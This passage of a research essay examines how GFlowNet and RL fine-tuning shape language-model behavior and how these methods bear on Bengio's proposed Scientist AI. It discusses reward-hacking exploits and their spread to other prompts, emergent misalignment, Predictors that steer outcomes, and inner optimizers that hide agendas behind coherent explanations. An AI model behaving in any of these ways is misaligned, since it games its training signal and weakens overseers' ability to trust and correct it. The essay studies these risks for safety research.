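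Zhao's models also improved on problems outside their training set. After training on grade-school problems, one 1-billion-parameter model rose from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, and the one whose only pretraining collection of solved problems was TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. The gains were largest for models that had seen similar competition problems in pretraining. On much harder competition problems from 2022 to 2024, the models improved little or not at all in single attempts, but they solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts. The gain over 64 attempts would not be expected if training had only shifted probability among solutions the models already sampled often.

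These gains on new problems also show that the target doesn't fully describe what training does. With a pass-or-fail grader, the filtered model is right every time on any training problem that the reference model can solve at all, even once in a million attempts. But this doesn't determine how the network will generalize to other problems. GFlowNet training could also produce new behavior through generalization, because it updates the same kind of network. Hu's sampler, for example, solved five-number sums after training only on shorter ones.

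### Staying close to the starting model

Training on a model's own samples can also preserve what it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning over dozens of settings, then tested the model on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar results on the new task but lost much more of its earlier ability. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

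Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models. Measures based on changes in the network's parameters explained much less of it.

Shenfeld and colleagues also separated the effect of training on fresh samples from the model from the effect of penalizing wrong answers. Models trained only on their own correct answers forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO, while models trained with a method that penalized wrong answers but took all its text from outside sources forgot roughly as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning. So the reduced forgetting came from the source of the samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, similarly explains that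 the model samples answers to which it already assigns a reasonable probability, which keeps each update close to the current distribution.

This evidence applies well to on-policy GFlowNet fine-tuning. It applies less clearly to training with a replay buffer or human demonstrations, because Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study methods that learn from both the model's new samples and older or outside ones.

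They also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful model closest to the original, which is the filtered model if the model being trained can represent it. The proof builds on an idealized update that keeps only the successful answers and fits the model to them. Small gradient steps can end at a different model. In the example with methods A and B, the closest successful model has a ratio of two to one, but the gradient steps had already reached four to one. Zhao's finding of convergence on one format also suggests that this can happen. Reinforcement learning can stay closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning does and still overshoot the closest successful model.

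The image experiment supports this reading. Because the task was simple, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the original model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, a model trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model forgot no more than that model had. Forgetting seems to depend more on the resulting distribution than on the algorithm, which is encouraging for a sampler that matches its target.

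A rare strategy can become much more common even when the divergence is small. Raising an exploit from 0.1% to 10% of answers, while reducing all other answers proportionally, adds only 0.10 to the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used. A harmless shift between two equally common formats, from 50% each to 90% and 10%, adds 0.51. A model that stays close to its starting point also keeps any exploits it started with.

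### Prompts where the strategy earns nothing

Zhao's gains extended to new problems, which is desirable. Because prompts share the same parameters, an exploit could also spread to prompts where it was never rewarded. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic tasks with a loophole in the grader. During training, the prompt included an instruction that pointed to the loophole, and the models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the exploitation almost disappeared. They conclude that the behavior depended on the prompt and had not become a general habit. A per-prompt target allows this separation because prompts with and without the instruction have different targets. But here reward maximization produced the separation without an explicit target for the prompt that lacked the instruction.

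In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow behavior such as reward hacking leads to wider misbehavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents did not protect it from this effect. Some of the study's prompts described exploitation as acceptable or requested it, similar to the approach in *Countdown-Code*. Matching a target on the training tasks would not rule out emergent misalignment, since the misbehavior appears on other prompts.

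The starting model also affects whether there is a latent behavior to amplify. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that one starting model changed more than another when both were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. In another test, the researchers replaced the math questions with random tokens. Training with the usual math instruction around the tokens affected accuracy very differently from training on the tokens alone. A familiar instruction can therefore bring out a strategy, and random updates can reinforce it, even when there is no problem to solve.

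Developers could extend the restraint to more prompts by including ordinary prompts in training and scoring every answer to them zero. For these prompts, Z is exactly one and the target is the reference model. If an exploit had spread to such a prompt and its probability had risen from 0.1% to 2%, a typical answer with the exploit would have a residual of about 3.0, which would push its probability down strongly. A batch of 64 answers would have a 73% chance of containing at least one such answer. This would protect prompts similar to the added ones, but developers would have to guess where a strategy might spread.

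No published experiment appears to have planted a latent strategy in a model and then fine-tuned that model with a GFlowNet loss. Cho and colleagues list uses of GFlowNets with language models, from filling gaps in text to writing prompts for image generators, but these are meant to produce better or more varied outputs. PosteriorBench comes closest because its behaviors have known starting probabilities, but it rewards those behaviors directly.

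Zhao's method would make the missing test fairly simple. Researchers could add a marked strategy to the pretraining text, fine-tune one copy of the model with PPO and another with trajectory balance, and count how often each copy uses the strategy. With a pass-or-fail grader, they could estimate the target share by sampling the original model and measuring how many of the passing answers use the strategy. They could also measure how far the strategy spreads by testing both copies on prompts where it earns no reward.

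## The same training inside Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its designers want to keep out tendencies that models learn from human text, such as flattery or self-preservation. But the design includes a model that samples explanations much as Hu's sampler does. Whether those tendencies can enter through that model depends on where its training starts and what it rewards.

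### A Predictor and an Explainer

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories to explain observed data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Both should approximate Bayesian posteriors. The researchers suggest training both with GFlowNets, and add that such methods had so far produced only short theories in narrow domains.

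In the short term, their plan is for developers to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it as a guardrail that blocks another system's actions when harm seems too likely. In the long term, developers would train the whole system from scratch, because a model pretrained to imitate people may have absorbed human-like agency. The short-term version therefore starts from the kind of model whose inherited strategies Zhao's and Shao's teams studied.

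Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned the long-term version into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to build such a system. The main component is now the Predictor, which takes a context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset.

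Before training, a separate program rewrites the data so that every record is true. If a claim that the Earth is flat appears on a website, the program records that the claim appeared there on a certain date. Only measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as plain facts. Users can then ask whether something is true, rather than what a person would write about it.

The Explainer suggests hidden statements that may help answer a question. If a researcher wrote that a compound lowers blood pressure, one hidden statement is that the compound does lower it, and another might be that its manufacturer paid the researcher. The Predictor assigns these statements probabilities, samples whether each is true, and averages the resulting predictions. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a learned amortized proposal model and compare its output to chains of thought, citing Hu's work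 among others. The Predictor estimates whether each statement is true, whereas the frozen model in Hu's method scored the wording of a chain.

### Feedback from the world and samples inside training

The main restriction on training is consequence-invariance. Training must not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects that its released answers have, or would have, on the world. For example, developers may not release several saved versions and keep the one with the fewest forecasting errors, because that version's answers could have made the world easier to predict. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

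Bengio and colleagues also define this property mathematically. If we swap possible futures that have the same past and the same prior probability, and change every question to match, a consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same probabilities as before. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and any released forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. If the Predictor assigns a 70% probability to a step right at +3, it pulls the marker toward +5. Mirroring left and right then requires it to assign a 70% probability to a step left at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5. So it can't steer toward +5 from both sides of zero. It can still steer toward zero, because mirroring leaves zero in place.

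A new network will almost certainly break this symmetry by accident, so the researchers instead require the training updates to treat a Predictor and its mirrored version alike. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to verify from a system's behavior, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work.

Bengio and colleagues use "on-policy" in a different sense from Hu's. They mean a loop through the outside world, in which released answers have effects and those effects change the model, and they exclude that loop. The informal rule still allows a model to sample a million explanations, score each one against the fixed dataset and update on every one without receiving any information about deployment, which is fully on-policy training in Hu's sense.

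Consequence-invariance therefore removes one reason a tendency might grow, which is that it led people to act in a certain way. An explanation can still become more common through selection, popularity and spread.

### How the Explainer would learn

The Explainer's samples do drive updates to the Predictor. During training, the Explainer proposes hidden statements, the Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the resulting gradients train the Predictor on facts that nobody observed directly. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

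The researchers don't specify a loss for the Explainer or say how its parameters are initialized, so it's unclear whether its own samples would drive its updates. With a GFlowNet loss like Hu's, they would. Training the Explainer only to imitate written explanations would avoid this loop, but it would copy human habits directly. The researchers do say that any learned component that chooses which tools to use should count as successful when it improves the Predictor's training objective, not when it achieves something in the world. If the same rule applied to the Explainer, it would learn from the scores of its own proposals.

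The target could still be safer than Hu's. The prior in Scientist AI is meant to be broad and neutral and to favor shorter theories, and the posterior does not include a pretrained model's probabilities. If the Explainer's target came from that prior and the fit to the data, it would give no special weight to pretrained habits, like the target in Hu's random-number task. Inherited habits would then affect which explanations are sampled during training, but not the ideal end point. A short-term guardrail with a target like the one for Hu's stories would lack this advantage, because its target would include the pretrained model's probabilities.

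Sampling remains a serious limitation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to a person with poor sight trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Their remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. The 2026 design adds a rule that whenever a record reports that someone asserted something, the Explainer must include the truth of that assertion among its hidden statements.

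Like the seeds in Hu's replay buffer, both measures bring explanations into training whether or not the Explainer tends to produce them. They don't help with explanations that nobody has written down. For example, an author's undisclosed motive would have to come from the Explainer's own proposals, and if the Explainer almost never proposes motives, the Predictor gets little training in judging them.

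### Explanations that score well without being true

With a perfect Predictor, the choice of hidden statements would not matter. For any statement S, the rules of probability give

P(harm) = P(S) × P(harm | S) + P(not S) × P(harm | not S)

The average is the same whichever statement S the Explainer proposes. But with an imperfect Predictor, some statements lead to better estimates than others, and an Explainer could learn to propose statements that score well for the wrong reason.

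In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues suggest a GFlowNet objective that favors short explanations which reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. Consider an invented case in which the true probability of harm is 20%. Measured as entropy, that leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, where an even chance is 1 bit and certainty is 0. The Explainer can propose either of two statements:

| Hidden statement | Chance that it is true | Harm if true | Harm if false | Averaged estimate | Uncertainty left |
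|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has a hidden motive | 50% | 39% | 1% | 20% | 0.52 bits |
| The plan passed a review | 90% | 2% | 38% | 5.6% | 0.22 bits |

The Predictor judges the first statement correctly. Its one mistake on the second is the chance of harm for reviewed plans, which should be 18%, bringing the average back to 20%. Perhaps it overrates reviews because people often write that reviewed plans are safe. This mistake makes the second statement look more informative. If the reward is the number of bits removed and β is 10, the target makes the odds of proposing the review instead of the motive 20 times higher. This reward doesn't depend on what happens after deployment, so the informal rule doesn't exclude it.

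Hu's arithmetic experiment had a comparable flaw in its high reward for copied questions. Judging truth instead of wording should remove that exploit. Once the Predictor has accepted a statement, that statement is certain, so repeating it doesn't reduce uncertainty further. But the score still depends on a learned model that can be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to make a model's answers reflect what it has actually learned. They argue that the Predictor checks every stated step by estimating its probability, then uses those probabilities in the final prediction. A chain that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must break the rules of probability, which the training objective penalizes. They also expect that any hidden agenda that can be put into words will appear in sampled explanations, where auditors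 can find it.

In the invented case, the penalty would apply to the gap between the direct estimate of 20% and the 5.6% obtained through the review. Training can close that gap by correcting the 2% or by lowering the direct estimate. The full objective, rather than consistency alone, decides between them, because the researchers require the true posterior to be its only minimum. Before training reaches that minimum, the result depends on how much evidence about reviewed plans it uses and on which explanations it samples. The Predictor is also not an independent check, since it learned about hidden statements from the Explainer's proposals. If both start from the same pretrained model, they may make the same mistake about reviews.

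Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved ELK. The Predictor could hold knowledge that never appears as a statement, or it could contain an inner optimizer (a learned search process with its own objective). The optimizer might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They respond that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or need a coordinated pattern of errors, and they rely on the safety bound to make that pattern unlikely.

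In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he expects that, with enough data and computation, the system may fail to give users information it could work out, but users can trust its highly confident answers. Asked which part might prove difficult, he said the meaning of hidden statements could drift away from what the words ordinarily mean. He had arguments that this would not happen but could not rule it out completely, and he suggested checking the meanings against those in a normal language model.

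### The safety bound

Even with the right target, training could pass through a dangerous Predictor on the way. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then bound the probability that a training run has produced such a Predictor by any given step:

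P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by sorting Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. C_bad resembles the amplification factor, but it compares whole Predictors across possible training runs instead of answers from one model.

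If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start, and training raises that share by at most a factor of 1,000, then at most one in a million is dangerous after training. The proof is short. In every band, the initial share is at most R_shell and the later share is at most C_bad times the initial share, so the later share is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands preserves this bound. The hard part is showing that the product is small. The formal assumption requires only that C_bad be finite, and the bound is uninformative if the product is above one.

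The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to miss a danger on 100 turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any single one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10^−20,000. The researchers present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio made a similar argument using Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes 100 such moves, random play has a 10^−200 chance of winning.

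For C_bad, they argue that no training signal directly favors dangerous Predictors. Training can favor them only if dangerousness happens to correlate with something that affects the optimizer, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss.

### What a pretrained start would change

The informal argument relies on a randomly initialized Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues state that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. They add that experiments with a pretrained start could provide evidence about the safety and accuracy of their approach. The Explainer, however, can start from a pretrained model. Their definition of a prediction includes predictions averaged over the Explainer's statements, so a pretrained Explainer would change the distribution from which the bound starts.

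Pretraining weakens the counting argument for R_shell. A Go program that has learned to imitate strong players might find a good enough move 99% of the time. Its chance of finding 100 in a row would be about 37%, not 10^−200. The chatbot's 10,000 errors could also come from one habit, such as treating any reassuring reply as safe. If one starting model in 1,000 in some band had that habit and was dangerous because of it, R_shell would be at least 0.001, no matter how many separate errors the harm required.

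An appendix to the 2026 argument accounts for this problem with a term K, the initialization distortion. Dangerous Predictors can be e^K times as common under the actual initialization as under a neutral reference distribution. If the neutral share were 10^−20,000 and the actual share 0.001, K would be about 46,000 and would cancel almost all of the benefit from counting. The formula would still hold, but it would no longer give such a small number.

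The same appendix suggests that a cautious initialization can help. A new network whose outputs start near 50% is unlikely to rate a harm at less than 1%, so it should rarely dismiss a danger, whereas a pretrained model may already dismiss many dangers with confidence. However, the guardrail in the formal definition compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer, rather than applying a fixed limit to the probability of harm. If a network returns about 50% for everything, the two log-odds are nearly equal, so a guardrail with a clearly positive threshold would block nothing. The network's own answers might do little damage, but it would be a poor screen for another system. Even at random initialization, then, one simple property, such as outputs near 50%, can produce thousands of errors together.

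The effect on C_bad is less clear. If dangerous Predictors already make up a tenth of a band, training can raise their share at most tenfold. A pretrained start could therefore lower C_bad while making the product much worse. But pretrained models have general habits that a few updates can strengthen across many prompts, even when the training signal doesn't favor them, as happened with code under Shao's coin-toss rewards. Bengio and colleagues propose a test that would apply here. Among Predictors with similar loss, it checks whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimizer can predict which ones have a stand-in for the dangerous behavior.

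Symmetric training doesn't remove an inherited preference either. In the number-line example, a Predictor that starts out steering toward +5 has a mirror image that steers toward −5. A consequence-invariant update treats the two alike, so it has no built-in tendency to correct whichever one the developer started from. The loss may later correct the preference by pulling either Predictor toward the posterior. The researchers count any asymmetry present at the start as part of the initialization distortion.

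The theorem also requires that training reach only sets of Predictors that had nonzero probability at initialization, a condition that starting from a single pretrained model would violate. Random initialization spreads probability over a wide range of networks. If every run starts from the same pretrained file, one Predictor has all the probability, and the first update that changes any answer produces a Predictor that had probability zero. Adding random noise to the file could satisfy the condition, but the altered copies would probably share most of the original model's behaviors, so almost none or almost all of them might be dangerous. Developers would have to examine that particular model, because they could learn little about it by counting all possible Predictors.

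None of this implies that a pretrained start is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result: whatever the starting point, the guarded system approaches the safety of a perfect one as the Predictor approaches the posterior. This requires accurate training and a guardrail that would be adequate with perfect probabilities. It doesn't cover runs that stop early, when inherited habits matter most. Experiments could compare random and pretrained starts at equal loss. Bengio and colleagues note that finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that they are rare, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

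### Can a predictor stay separate from an agent?

Critics of the 2025 proposal argued that it distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a player once somebody plays its highest-rated move. They also expected that a powerful hypothesis generator would form hypotheses about itself, and that persistent errors in its model of the world could act like goals even without a hidden agenda.

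Defenders accept that agency comes in degrees, but they think a system's training signal matters more than what its output is called. A system trained on the results of long sequences of actions is selected for causing those results. An oracle, which only answers questions, is meant to choose its answers by their truth, regardless of what people do with them. A developer can still build an agent around an oracle, but doesn't have to. One critic replied that people may use the answers very directly, for instance by asking which code to put into a robot and then installing it.

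The later design moves such decisions into a scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor that auditors can inspect. In his talk, Bengio said that users who ask what an agent would do to reach a goal again face the usual problems of agency, including harmful subgoals. Users can avoid these problems by asking only factual questions. The Explainer makes it harder to separate the two kinds of question, because it may need to propose what people want or plan to explain what they wrote. How often it proposes that someone is lying, and about whom, depends on its training, although proposing this is not itself a lie.

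Another objection is that a less agentic method may need more computation to reach the same level of ability, and the extra computation could bring back some of the agency the method was meant to avoid. Nobody has measured the net effect. Bengio and colleagues expect the opposite for Scientist AI, because more computation should bring its answers closer to a single correct posterior. For the Explainer, that expectation holds only if the additional samples include the explanations it would otherwise miss.
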